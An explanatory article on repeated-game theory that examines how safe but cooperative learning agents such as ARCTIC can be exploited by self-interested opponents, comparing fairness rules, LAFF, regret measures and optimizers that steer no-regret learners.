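# How cooperative agents are exploited by opponents who take more than a fair share

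## The gap between a safe payoff and a fair one

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several parties do, and much of it concerns cooperation. Two firms, countries or computer programs can often produce more together than apart, but each would also like the bigger share. Cooperation is therefore risky for an agent (anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a company or a program), because the other side may take advantage of it to hurt the agent or to benefit itself.

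A common protection is a strategy that guarantees the agent a minimum average payoff against any opponent, however hostile. But an opponent that seeks more for itself, without aiming to harm the agent, can still keep nearly all the gains from cooperation and leave the agent slightly above that minimum. The agent then gets a poor deal even though the guarantee holds.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

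The standard model of the conflict between cooperating and helping oneself is the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in early 1950. The story of two arrested accomplices, each with an offer from the prosecutor, came later. The game has two players, Row and Column, who each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs below, with Row's listed first, come from *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation* (Roman, Dennis and colleagues, 2021).

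| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3/4, 3/4 | 0, 1 |
| Row defects | 1, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 |

Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, 1 instead of 3/4 against a cooperator and 1/4 instead of 0 against a defector. A player's *best response* is the strategy that gives it the highest payoff against a given strategy of the other player. In a single round, the best response is always to defect. An *equilibrium* (or Nash equilibrium) is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own. The single round has exactly one equilibrium, in which both players defect.

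Mutual defection leaves both players with 1/4 when both could have had 3/4, so it is not *Pareto-optimal*. An outcome is Pareto-optimal when nothing can improve it for one party without making another worse off. The other three cells of the table are Pareto-optimal, including the two lopsided ones. If Row has 0 and Column has 1, any change that helps Row takes something from Column. Pareto-optimality therefore rules out waste regardless of how the payoffs are divided.

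The *floor* is the highest average payoff an agent can guarantee itself whatever the others do. To find Row's floor, we work out the worst that Column could do against each of Row's strategies, then pick the strategy with the best worst case. If Row cooperates with probability p, the worst case is that Column defects, which gives Row an average of (1 − p)/4. This is highest at p = 0, so Row's floor is 1/4, which it can guarantee by always defecting. In symbols, the floor is max min E[u], where the maximum is over the agent's own strategies, the minimum is over the opponent's, and E[u] is the agent's expected payoff. It is usually called the maximin value, though Roman and colleagues write "minimax value" for the same formula.

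When the same two players play repeatedly, a strategy can depend on what happened in earlier rounds. Tit for tat, the best-known example, cooperates in the first round and then repeats the opponent's previous move. A player who defects against it every second round earns 1 in that round and 0 in the next, when tit for tat retaliates, so both sides average 1/2. A patient player does better by always cooperating, which earns 3/4 per round. Against a player who cooperates unconditionally, though, the best response is still to defect every time.

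### How much a cooperator can lose and stay safe

Suppose Row always cooperates and Column defects in a fraction q of the rounds. Row earns 3/4 when Column cooperates and nothing when Column defects, an average of (3/4)(1 − q). Column earns 3/4 when it cooperates and 1 when it defects, an average of (3/4)(1 − q) + q = 3/4 + q/4.

| Share of rounds in which Column defects | Row's average | Column's average | Total |
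|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 1/4 | 0.563 | 0.813 | 1.375 |
| 1/2 | 0.375 | 0.875 | 1.25 |
| 2/3 | 0.25 | 0.917 | 1.167 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

At q = 1/2, Row averages 0.375, half of what mutual cooperation would bring, and Column averages 0.875. Row gains 0.125 over the floor of 0.25 and Column gains 0.625, so Column takes five sixths of the surplus. Even so, Row stays above its floor until q reaches 2/3. Row loses 0.03 for every 0.01 that Column adds to its own average, so their combined payoff falls. Every pair of averages in the table is still Pareto-optimal, because no pattern of play would give Row more without giving Column less.

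If Column cared only about its own payoff, it would go past q = 1/2 to q = 1 against unconditional cooperation, pushing Row down to 0, far below the floor of 1/4. Row can guard against this by cooperating only while its running average is above 1/4 and defecting otherwise. In the long run, no opponent can then hold Row noticeably below 1/4. But Column can use the threshold to work out exactly how much it can take. Its best response is to defect in just under two thirds of the rounds, which keeps Row's average slightly above 1/4 and gives Column almost 11/12.

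### Why an equilibrium need not be fair

A split this uneven can last even between players who both understand the game. This follows from the main result on repeated games, called the folk theorem because it circulated among game theorists for years before anyone published it. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, state it as follows. Suppose some pattern of play gives each player an average payoff above the lowest the others could hold that player to (in the prisoner's dilemma above, again the floor of 1/4). If the players discount the future little enough, the infinitely repeated game has an equilibrium with exactly those average payoffs.

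The proof is short. The players follow the pattern that produces the chosen payoffs. If one of them deviates, the others hold that player to its minimum payoff in every later round. A patient player would lose more in those later rounds than it gained in the round when it deviated.

In the split at q = 1/2, Row is supposed to cooperate in every round while Column alternates between cooperating and defecting. If either departs from this, both defect from then on. Let the discount factor δ be the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round. Row is most tempted to defect in a round where Column is due to cooperate. If Row sticks to the pattern, it gets 3/4 now, 0 in the next round, 3/4 in the one after, and so on, which is worth (3/4)/(1 + δ) per round on average. If Row defects, it gets 1 now and 1/4 in every later round, which is worth 1 − (3/4)δ. Sticking to the pattern is at least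 as good when 3δ² − δ − 1 ≥ 0, which means δ must be about 0.77 or more. Column stops gaining from a departure at much lower values of δ. Equal cooperation backed by the same threat holds when δ is at least 1/3.

The unequal split needs more patience than the equal one, mostly from the player who does worse. Accepting the arrangement is still Row's best response, because 0.375 beats the 0.25 Row would get once Column responded to a rebellion. As δ approaches 1, splits with q closer to 2/3 also become equilibria, as do their mirror images, in which Row takes more.

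The threat in this example is also credible, unlike some threats in folk theorems. Fudenberg and Maskin point out that punishing someone forever may hurt the punishers so much that they would rather not carry it out. In the prisoner's dilemma, the punishment is mutual defection, which is already an equilibrium of the single round, so neither player gains by being the only one to stop defecting.

The result also holds under different ways of counting future payoffs. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Swistak, 2025) explains that the term "folk theorems" is plural because different versions of the repeated game have the same abundance of equilibria. If both players know in advance which round is last, however, both defect in that round, hence also in the one before, and so on back to the start, so defection throughout is the only equilibrium outcome. But Fudenberg and Maskin show that a small chance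 that a player is "irrational" in a suitable way restores the whole range of outcomes in a long but finite game.

Repetition therefore makes cooperation possible but does not determine its terms. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) raise this as a limit of strategies that rely on punishment, because players may disagree over which of the infinitely many equilibria they prefer, and poor equilibria remain available alongside good ones. Calling Column's 0.875 unfair requires a standard from outside equilibrium theory.

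### Four rules for a fair share

Economists have proposed several such standards. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) lists four common ones as welfare functions, which rank outcomes by combining the players' payoffs. Let V₁ and V₂ be the two players' average payoffs, and d₁ and d₂ their disagreement values, which are what they get if they fail to agree. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a natural choice for both disagreement values is the floor, 1/4. Let M₁ and M₂ be the highest payoffs each player could reach. Each rule picks one Pareto-optimal outcome as the fair one.

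| Rule | The fair outcome is the one that | Does it need payoffs that are comparable between players? |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | makes (V₁ − d₁) × (V₂ − d₂) as large as possible | No |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | makes (V₁ − d₁)/(V₂ − d₂) equal to (M₁ − d₁)/(M₂ − d₂) | No |
| Egalitarian | makes the smaller of V₁ − d₁ and V₂ − d₂ as large as possible | Yes |
| Utilitarian | makes V₁ + V₂ as large as possible | Yes |

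The Nash rule picks the outcome with the largest product of the players' gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives each player the same fraction of the most it could have hoped to gain. The egalitarian rule maximizes the smaller gain, and the utilitarian rule maximizes the total payoff. All four are impartial, meaning that swapping the players' names changes nothing, and they agree in a symmetric game such as this prisoner's dilemma, where the fair share is 3/4 each. The split at q = 1/2 is unfair under all four rules. Compared with the fair split, it lowers the product of gains from 0.25 to 0.078, the smaller gain from 0.5 to 0.125 and the total payoff from 1.5 to 1.25. It also gives one player five times the other's gain, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule requires equal gains in this game.

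The last column of the table matters because payoffs in game theory measure how strongly a player prefers one outcome to another in an arbitrary unit, much as temperature scales do for heat. Multiplying all of Column's payoffs by four changes neither Column's preferences nor the equilibria of the game, and the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules still select mutual cooperation. But the egalitarian rule now has Column always cooperate while Row defects in 6 of every 13 rounds, because Column's gains look so large that Row needs compensation. The utilitarian rule has Row always cooperate while Column always defects, since each unit Row gives up seems to give Column more than one unit. If nobody may fall below the floor, the utilitarian outcome is q = 2/3, the same point to which a selfish Column would have driven the guarded Row.

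Whether a rule should respond to the factor of four depends on what the factor represents. If it is only a change of units, it gives no reason to choose a different outcome. If Column benefits four times as much from each unit (say the payoffs are doses of a medicine and Column is far sicker), a rule that ignores the factor leaves out something many people would consider relevant. Economists who doubt that anyone can compare benefits between people have a reason to prefer the Nash or the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. Under the Nash rule, an improvement in the available outcomes can leave one player worse off. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule avoids that, but removing an option it did not select can change which of the remaining options it selects.

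"Fair share" is therefore well defined only after someone specifies a fairness rule. The choice of rule hardly matters in symmetric games, but in asymmetric ones, such as the version of Bach or Stravinsky that Stastny and colleagues use, different defensible rules favour different players.

### Adversaries and exploiters

An *adversarial* opponent tries to minimize the agent's payoff. An *exploitative* opponent tries to maximize its own payoff and takes more than its fair share, which reduces the agent's payoff even though harm isn't its aim. The two behave identically in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where both defect, and in repeated play against an unconditional cooperator, where both defect in every round.

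An adversary and an exploiter earn different payoffs against the guarded Row. The adversary keeps defecting, Row defects in return, and each ends up with 1/4. The adversary destroys the whole surplus and gains nothing by it. The exploiter cooperates in slightly more than a third of the rounds, so Row again finishes near 1/4, but the exploiter finishes near 11/12. Row's average payoff alone would barely distinguish the two cases, and a guarantee about Row's minimum payoff holds in both.

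Row's options against the two opponents are very different, though. Against the adversary, Row can get no more than 1/4, so a strategy that secures the floor is as good as any. The exploiter, however, depends on Row's cooperation. If Row withdrew it for good, the exploiter's payoff would drop from about 11/12 to 1/4, while Row would lose almost nothing. This gives Row a lot of leverage, which a strategy built only around the floor never uses.

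Roman and colleagues' learning algorithm, ARCTIC, keeps an agent's expected payoff close to the floor or above it, but they concede that an opponent could get the agent to accept less than its "fair share" as long as the agent receives more than the floor. They also recognize that simply demanding more would not solve the problem, because different successful ways to cooperate may pay the two sides differently. The agent would have to distinguish an opponent that follows another workable convention from one that is exploiting the agent.

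## A learner that is protected against enemies but not against exploiters

Roman and colleagues designed ARCTIC (Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation) to start a repeated game by defecting, add up whatever it earns above its floor, and risk up to that total by cooperating. An opponent that never cooperates gains almost nothing from ARCTIC, but one that cooperates now and then can gain a lot, because ARCTIC keeps cooperating as long as it has some of that total left to risk.

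In the prisoner's dilemma, both players get 1/4 when both defect. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1/4 and raises the other player's by 3/4, whatever the other player does. If Row cooperates in a fraction a of the rounds and Column in a fraction b, Row averages 1/4 − a/4 + 3b/4. Row therefore gets more than its floor of 1/4 whenever Column cooperates more than a third as often as Row does.

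### A budget for losses

A strategy is *ε-safe* if its expected payoff E[u] is at least v − ε whatever the opponent does, where v is the floor. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating with probability p lowers the expected payoff against a defector by p/4, so it is ε-safe when p is at most 4ε. This means only defection is safe at ε = 0, and every strategy is safe at ε = 1/4.

The idea comes from *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* (McCracken and Bowling, 2004), which addresses a different problem. A program that predicts its opponent's moves can win more than a cautious program, but it can lose badly when the prediction is wrong. The paper's algorithm considers only ε-safe strategies and plays the one that looks best against the predicted opponent. After each round, it adds to ε the round's expected payoff minus the safe value, plus a small allowance that shrinks over time. Because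 each loss reduces ε, a hostile opponent can take back no more than the agent has won plus the allowances, whose average per round tends to zero. The method was tested on 24 prediction programs from a rock-paper-scissors tournament. Fifteen scored significantly higher with it, and none scored significantly lower.

Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, studied a rule of this kind called "Risk What You've Won in Expectation", and ARCTIC's safety claim relies on their results. "In expectation" means that the running total uses the average payoff of the agent's randomized strategy, so a lucky draw doesn't enlarge the budget. "Exploitation" in their title means that the agent profits from its opponent's mistakes.

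Rock-paper-scissors is a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, and *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) describes Ganzfried and Sandholm's setting as repeated zero-sum play too. Such games have no surplus to divide. An opponent that maximizes its own payoff also minimizes the agent's, so an exploiter and an adversary are the same opponent and the floor protects against both. In the prisoner's dilemma, these two goals differ, and a guarantee carried over from zero-sum games covers only the adversary.

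### Two beliefs about the opponent

ARCTIC decides when to use its budget by combining two assumptions about the opponent. The adversarial assumption is that the opponent answers any strategy with whatever hurts the agent most, so the agent's best response is the safe strategy. The cooperation-promoting assumption is that the opponent's future behaviour depends on how cooperative the agent is now. If the agent cooperates with probability x or higher, the opponent's later cooperation won't fall, and if the probability is below x, it won't rise.

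1. Mix the two beliefs, with weight 1 − ε on the adversarial one and ε on the cooperative one.
2. Play a best response to the mixture.
3. Add the expected payoff against the opponent's play, minus the floor, to ε, which may not exceed 1.

Roman and colleagues call ε *risk capital*, after the money an investor is prepared to lose. It starts at 0, so ARCTIC defects first. If the opponent also defects, ARCTIC earns exactly the floor and ε stays at 0. If the opponent cooperates, ε grows. Modelling the opponent as a mix of a hostile player and a more predictable one is an established way to limit losses in zero-sum games. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) describes a version in which the opponent follows a predicted strategy with some probability and otherwise plays its best response. Planning for such an opponent amounts to choosing the best ε-safe strategy against the prediction.

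Suppose x = 1 and the cooperative belief is that the opponent will always cooperate after cooperation and always defect after defection. Cooperating now lowers ARCTIC's payoff by 1/4 but, with weight ε, raises it by 3/4 in each later round, discounted by γ per round. At γ = 0.9, the value Roman and colleagues used in their simulations, the later rounds count for about nine undiscounted ones, so ARCTIC cooperates once ε × 9 × 3/4 exceeds 1/4, or when ε is above about 0.04.

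That is much less than the 1/4 that full cooperation risks in one round. ARCTIC can therefore overdraw its budget once, by about 0.2, before it returns to defecting. Over a long game, this has no noticeable effect on the average, and the floor still holds.

### How a small risk compounds

In a single round, safety and cooperation conflict because the possible loss rises in proportion to the probability of cooperating. Proposition 5 of the ARCTIC paper shows that this conflict nearly disappears in a long game with a partner that reciprocates.

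An ε-safe strategy can start by cooperating with a small probability. If the partner reciprocates in the next round, the agent earns a little more than its floor and can risk that as well. Let αₖ be the highest probability of cooperating that the budget allows in round k, and let d be what a full cooperation brings back one round later. The proof shows that αₖ grows at most as fast as

αₖ = αₖ₋₁ + C αₖ₋₂, where C = d/(P − S).

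Here P − S is the loss from cooperating with a defector, 1/4 in the prisoner's dilemma. If C = 1, this is the rule that generates the Fibonacci numbers, whose growth rate approaches the golden ratio, about 1.62 per round. In general, the growth rate approaches Φ = (1 + √(1 + 4C))/2. The number of rounds before full cooperation is I ≈ log(1/ε)/log Φ. With C = 1, reaching full cooperation takes about ten rounds from an initial risk of 0.01 and about fifteen from 0.001.

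Over T rounds, an ε-safe strategy must fall short of the best possible result with the cooperative partner by at least

(I/T) V − dε (Φ^(I+1) − 1)/(Φ − 1),

where V is that best result. The first term is what the agent would have earned in the first I rounds by cooperating fully, and the second is what it earns while its budget builds up. Once I rounds have passed, the shortfall stops growing, so it becomes a negligible part of a long game.

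The bound is exact only if the agent's surplus in each round equals d times its previous cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, each new cooperation also lowers the agent's payoff by 1/4, which slows the process. If the partner cooperates exactly as often as the agent did one round earlier, accounting for this loss gives αₖ = 3αₖ₋₂ until cooperation is complete. The agent then cooperates fully from the ninth round on when it starts from ε = 0.01, and from the thirteenth when it starts from ε = 0.001. Cooperation still grows exponentially, so the conclusion holds.

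The proposition requires the partner to respond to cooperation as the belief describes, and the agent to know its floor and which actions count as cooperative. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (2022) points out that work on learning to cooperate usually makes very specific assumptions about how other agents learn, or assumes that they don't change at all. The proposition's only limit on how little the partner can give back is that d must be positive. When we include what the agent gives up by cooperating, the budget grows for any d above 1/4, while full reciprocation would mean d = 3/4, so a partner that returns slightly more than a third of what it receives will eventually get full cooperation.

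### What the trained agents scored

Roman and colleagues first simulated the algorithm directly, in 100-round games with 5% random moves, and averaged the results over 200 runs. ARCTIC soon cooperated at about the rate x with tit for tat and with players that held the cooperative belief. It was slower to cooperate with a copy of itself and hardly cooperated at all with a player that always defected.

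They then trained neural networks by reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts an agent's behaviour towards higher reward. The threshold x was 0.5. They instilled the cooperative belief by training the agent in an environment where the belief was true. Its opponent was rewarded for the sum of both players' payoffs while the agent cooperated enough, and only for its own payoff otherwise. ARCTIC's network also received the current value of ε as input. The tests paired ARCTIC with a baseline learner without any special belief, an adversary, and an agent with only the cooperative belief. Each score is a total over 100 rounds, averaged over three training seeds and 300 rollouts (test games).

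The purely cooperative agent did well with its own copy, with each scoring 55.21. Against the baseline learner, it scored 9.91 to the learner's 70.29, far less than the 25 it would have received from constant mutual defection. Its result against the adversary was almost the same, 9.89 to 70.34, because a selfish learner and an enemy both defect against such an agent.

The results below list ARCTIC's score first. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or a smaller animal alone. If both go after the stag, each scores 1. A hunter who goes after the smaller animal scores 3/4 if the other went after the stag and 1/4 if not, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone scores 0.

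| ARCTIC's partner | Prisoner's dilemma, ε starts at 0 | Prisoner's dilemma, ε starts at 1 | Stag hunt, ε starts at 0 | Stag hunt, ε starts at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | 24.82, 25.56 | 24.64, 26.06 | 24.85, 25.31 | 24.60, 25.82 |
| Baseline learner | 24.83, 25.54 | 24.65, 26.05 | 94.31, 78.61 | 95.19, 81.92 |
| Cooperative agent | 57.84, 46.72 | 56.23, 50.46 | 93.52, 78.17 | 94.56, 82.03 |
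| Its own copy | 34.12 each | 45.35 each | 27.02 each | 73.36 each |

ARCTIC stays within half a point of its floor against the adversary in every column. It does poorly when paired with a copy of itself, because both agents wait for evidence of goodwill and neither gives the other much. In the stag hunt, they remain close to 25 although 100 was available. Starting with ε at 1 raises that score to 73.36 and lowers the score against the adversary by only a quarter of a point. Two baseline learners average 99.53 each in the stag hunt, but a baseline learner gets 0.13 against the adversary.

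The adversary earns 74.84 in that last match, where it could have earned nearly 100 by cooperating. It gives up some of its own payoff to hurt its partner. An exploiter would have cooperated, because cooperating is the best response to a cooperator in the stag hunt. The game therefore tests protection against a partner who wants to do harm, but not against one who wants a larger share.

The prisoner's dilemma could test that, but not with the agents in this experiment. Each cooperation lowers the cooperator's score by 1/4 and raises the partner's by 3/4, so how often each side cooperated can be calculated from the two scores. The cooperative agent cooperated in about 60% of rounds with the baseline learner, with ARCTIC and with its own copy, so it hardly responded to its partner. ARCTIC cooperated with it in about 49% of rounds, close to the threshold of 0.5, and so took 60% of the surplus.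 No other pairing had a substantial surplus to divide unequally.

A harder test would use an opponent trained to earn as much as possible from ARCTIC. *Profit is the Red Team* (2026) tested AI agents this way in economic games, and its opponent relied mainly on negotiation tactics such as creating urgency.

### An opponent that defects half the time

Roman and colleagues do not report such a test, but their published update rule is simple enough that we can calculate what would happen. The calculation assumes that the opponent defects with probability 1/2 in every round, whatever ARCTIC does, and that x is 1.

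| Round | ε before | ARCTIC's move | ARCTIC's expected payoff | Opponent's expected payoff | ε after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Defect | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.375 | Cooperate | 0.375 | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | Cooperate | 0.375 | 0.875 | 0.625 |
| 6 | 0.875 | Cooperate | 0.375 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 7 and later | 1 | Cooperate | 0.375 | 0.875 | 1 |

After a single round, ε is far above the 0.04 that makes cooperation worthwhile. A more cautious version that waited for ε to reach its cap would defect for three rounds and then cooperate just as steadily. Once it cooperates, ARCTIC earns 0.375 per round, like the unconditional cooperator in the earlier example. This is still above the floor of 0.25, so ARCTIC counts each round of exploitation as a profit, and its risk capital ε never falls. Without the cap, ε would grow by another 0.125 each round.

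Over 100 rounds, ARCTIC would collect about 38 points and the opponent about 87. ARCTIC's score alone would not look alarming, because it is higher than the 34.12 that the trained version earned with a copy of itself (at a different x).

The opponent can take more by repeating a fixed cycle of one cooperation and two defections. Suppose ε follows the opponent's actual moves. ARCTIC's opening defection earns 1 and raises ε to 0.75. The opponent's next two defections each lower ε by 0.25, and its following cooperation raises ε by 0.5, back to 0.75, so the cycle can go on forever. ARCTIC cooperates in every round after the first and averages exactly its floor of 0.25, while the opponent averages 11/12. If x is 0.5, the opponent has less to take because ARCTIC cooperates only half the time, but the opponent needs to cooperate in only one round out of six. It would average about 0.58, while ARCTIC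 would again average 0.25.

ε is a single running total of payoffs, and two very different opponents can produce the same total. The cooperative belief holds that the opponent's cooperation depends on the agent's. ARCTIC never checks this. As ε rises, it gives that belief more weight even when the opponent ignores everything it does. Against an opponent that truly defects at random half the time, the best response is to defect always, which earns 0.625. Against an exploiter that can change course, ARCTIC could demand better terms by cooperating less. The update rule gives it no reason to do either.

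### Defending a fair share instead of the floor

Roman and colleagues acknowledge that their method "does not protect the agent against exploitative agents", and they leave open how to tell such agents from partners who cooperate in a different but workable way. Since several styles of cooperation may succeed, designers would have to agree on one or build agents that adapt to several. In larger environments, the safe value that serves as the agent's floor may also be unknown. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, address this problem for zero-sum games such as poker by using the worst-case payoff of the agent's own strategy as the safe value, but their method does not address how to divide a surplus.

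*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) addresses the same tension in agents built on language models. It describes a robust agent as one that stops cooperating when it has evidence that the other side is uncooperative. Whether such an agent would stop cooperating with an opponent that cooperates half the time depends on what counts as evidence.

*Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games* (DiGiovanni and Tewari, 2021) is the closest later attempt at an answer. Its algorithm, LAFF (Lead and Follow Fairly), compares its average payoff with a fairness threshold above the floor. In the experiments, this threshold is the agent's share under the egalitarian rule, with the floors as disagreement values. LAFF first tries to learn a best response to the opponent. If its average stays below the threshold by more than learning errors could explain,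 it stops adapting, plays its part of the egalitarian outcome and punishes the opponent for departing from it.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the lightest punishment that works is one round of defection after each defection. An opponent that defects in half the rounds would then average 0.5 against LAFF, compared with 0.875 against ARCTIC. That is less than the 0.75 it could get by cooperating. (This too is a calculation from the published definitions.)

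Enforcing a fair share can leave an agent with less than it could guarantee itself. In DiGiovanni and Tewari's version of the game of Chicken, each player can yield or hold firm. If only one holds firm, that player gets 1 and the other gets 0.25. If both yield they get 0.5 each, and if both hold firm they get nothing. Yielding therefore guarantees at least 0.25, while taking turns gives both players an average of 0.625. If the opponent always holds firm, an agent that keeps taking turns gets 0.25 in half the rounds and 0 in the other half. Its average is 0.125, half of what it could guarantee by yielding. The opponent averages 0.5, less than the 0.625 it would have had by taking turns. ARCTIC's method would not allow a permanent loss of this kind, but LAFF allows it in order to make holding firm a bad choice for the opponent. LAFF's guarantee against adversaries therefore excludes opponents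 who could profit too much from an agent that plays safe.

The same drawback appears in DiGiovanni and Tewari's experiments, which averaged 50 trials of each of 11 games. A "bully" program that insists on the terms best for itself earned 0.91 per round against a standard learning algorithm but only 0.61 against LAFF. A second copy of LAFF earned 0.77 in the bully's place, so anyone choosing a program to play against LAFF would have done better with LAFF than with the bully. But against the bully, LAFF earned 0.49, while the standard learner, which gave in, earned 0.63. Refusing bad terms helps only if it influences which programs people choose to deploy, because giving in earns more against a bully that is already running and can't change.

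LAFF also puts its own payoff ahead of its partner's. One of its components searches for the terms most favourable to LAFF that an unresisting partner will accept. When LAFF played the standard learner, LAFF got 0.90 and the learner got 0.66.

DiGiovanni and Tewari acknowledge that a fixed threshold may prevent cooperation with algorithms that use a different but reasonable standard of fairness. If the partner's rule gives LAFF less than its egalitarian share, LAFF treats this disagreement about fairness as exploitation and punishes the partner. Lowering the threshold would let LAFF accept more of these partners, but a bully could then insist on the same terms.

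## Learners with no regrets who are steered by a leader

ARCTIC keeps an agent near or above its floor, which is the same whatever the opponent does. Researchers who study learning in games usually hold an agent to a stricter standard. They measure its *regret*, which is how much more it could have earned against the moves its opponent actually made.

Let aₜ be the opponent's action in round t, bₜ the learner's action and u the learner's payoff. *External regret* compares the learner's total with that of the best single action it could have repeated throughout:

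max over b of Σ [u(aₜ, b) − u(aₜ, bₜ)].

*Swap regret* allows finer corrections. For each action the learner used, we choose a replacement and substitute it in every round where the learner used that action:

max over π of Σ [u(aₜ, π(bₜ)) − u(aₜ, bₜ)],

where π assigns a replacement to each action. Swap regret is never smaller than external regret, because π may replace everything with the same action. An algorithm is *no-regret* if its expected external regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds against every opponent, so that the average per round tends to zero. A *no-swap-regret* algorithm meets the same condition for swap regret.

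A no-regret learner also averages at least its floor in the long run because, whatever the opponent did, some single action would have earned at least that much. It often earns more. Against the opponent that defects at random in half the rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a no-regret learner ends up defecting and earns 0.625 per round, while ARCTIC earns 0.375.

### A driver who never swerves

In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each can swerve or dare. This version has a higher payoff for mutual swerving than the one DiGiovanni and Tewari used:

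| | Column swerves | Column dares |
|---|---|---|
| Row swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Row dares | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each player has a floor of 1, which they can guarantee by swerving. With these floors as the disagreement values, all four fairness rules select mutual swerving, so the fair share is 3 each.

*Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2001) introduced a strategy named Bully for playing against learners. Bully works out the learner's best response to each of its own actions, then always plays the action that gives it the highest payoff given that response. In Chicken, Bully dares in every round because the learner's best response is to swerve, which gives Bully 4. If Bully swerved, the learner's best response would be to dare, and Bully would get 1.

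A learner that swerves in reply gets 1 per round. Daring would have earned it 0, so it has no external regret and no swap regret. It still gets only its floor, while Bully takes the whole surplus.

If both players take the fair outcome and swerve in every round, however, the learner has regret in the technical sense. It earns 3 per round but would have earned 4 by daring against the same moves, a regret of 1 per round. A no-regret learner therefore can't settle on mutual swerving, even with a willing partner. The best equal payoff compatible with no regret is an average of 2.67 each, which the players get by spending a third of the rounds in each of the three outcomes other than the crash.

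The calculation of regret holds the opponent's moves fixed, although a real opponent might have reacted to different play. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a player who cooperates with tit for tat earns 3/4 per round but has a regret of 1/4, because the calculation ignores the retaliation that defecting would have provoked. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure called Repeated Policy Regret that takes such reactions into account. Mutual cooperation would then no longer produce regret. But if Bully would dare whatever the learner did, the learner could do no better than swerve, so its regret would be zero on this measure too.

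Littman and Stone tested Bully and Godfather against Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that estimates the value of each action from experience. Godfather, a generalization of tit for tat, offers a pair of actions that gives both players more than their floors. If the opponent doesn't play its part, Godfather holds it to its floor in the next round. Each match lasted 30,000 rounds, and the scores below are averages over the last 5,000 rounds of 100 matches. The learner remembered its own previous action and chose at random in a tenth of the rounds. In all three games, each player scored 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection.

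| Game | Score of a second learner | Score of Bully | Score of Godfather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance | 1.66 | 2.85 | 2.81 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.20 | 1.20 | 2.95 |
| Chicken | 2.87 | 3.37 | 2.95 |

Bully did best in Chicken, where daring against a swerving opponent scored 3.5 and left the opponent with 1.5. The learner's score, calculated from its rate of random moves, is about 1.48, just under its floor.

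### What an optimizer can secure

Bully uses only fixed, unrandomized actions. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) asked how much any strategy could earn against a no-regret learner. Their *optimizer* is a player that knows it faces such a learner and plans accordingly.

Their benchmark is the *leader's outcome*, which game theorists name after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. The leader publicly commits to a strategy, possibly a randomized one, and the other player plays a best response, breaking ties in the leader's favor. The leader's outcome is the most the leader can get this way, and it is at least as good for the leader as any equilibrium of the single round.

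In Chicken, swerving is a best response for the follower whenever the leader dares with probability q of at least 1/2. The leader then averages 3 + q and the follower 3 − 2q. At q = 1/2, the leader gets 3.5 and the follower 2. The leader earns most by always daring (q = 1), which gives it 4 and the follower 1.

Deng and colleagues first prove that an optimizer can get arbitrarily close to the leader's outcome against any no-regret learner. The optimizer repeats the leader's strategy, adjusted slightly so that the desired reply is strictly better for the learner than any other. Every other reply then adds at least a fixed amount to the learner's regret. Because total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the share of rounds with other replies shrinks toward zero. The proof assumes that the learner has no action that other options always match or beat.

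In Chicken, no adjustment is necessary, because against an optimizer that always dares, the learner already earns 1 more by swerving than by daring. If the learner's total regret after 10,000 rounds is at most 200, it has dared in at most 200 of them. The optimizer therefore averages at least 3.92 per round, without knowing anything about how the learner works.

### How a learner's memory can work against it

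The optimizer can do even better against some popular algorithms. Deng and colleagues show this for *mean-based* algorithms, which nearly always choose an action whose total payoff so far is at or close to the highest. One of these is multiplicative weights, a standard method that shifts probability towards actions that have done well. In their example, the optimizer chooses the row and the learner chooses the column. The optimizer's payoff comes first, and s is a small positive number.

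| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, s | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. If the optimizer commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, and the optimizer loses 2. If it commits to Bottom half the time or less, no column gives the optimizer more than 0 on average. The optimizer's payoff as leader is therefore 0.

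The optimizer instead plays Top for the first half of the game and Bottom for the second. During the first half, the learner settles on Left, and Middle builds up a large negative total. When the optimizer switches, Left soon falls behind Right, whose total is 0. Middle is now the learner's best reply, but its total takes the whole second half to recover, so the learner plays Right in the meantime. The optimizer collects 2 per round while this lasts, an average of 1 over the whole game.

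The learner has almost no external regret, because no single column would have earned it more than about 0 over the whole game. But its swap regret is large, because replacing Right with Middle would have gained 1 in nearly every round of the second half, or about 1/2 per round overall.
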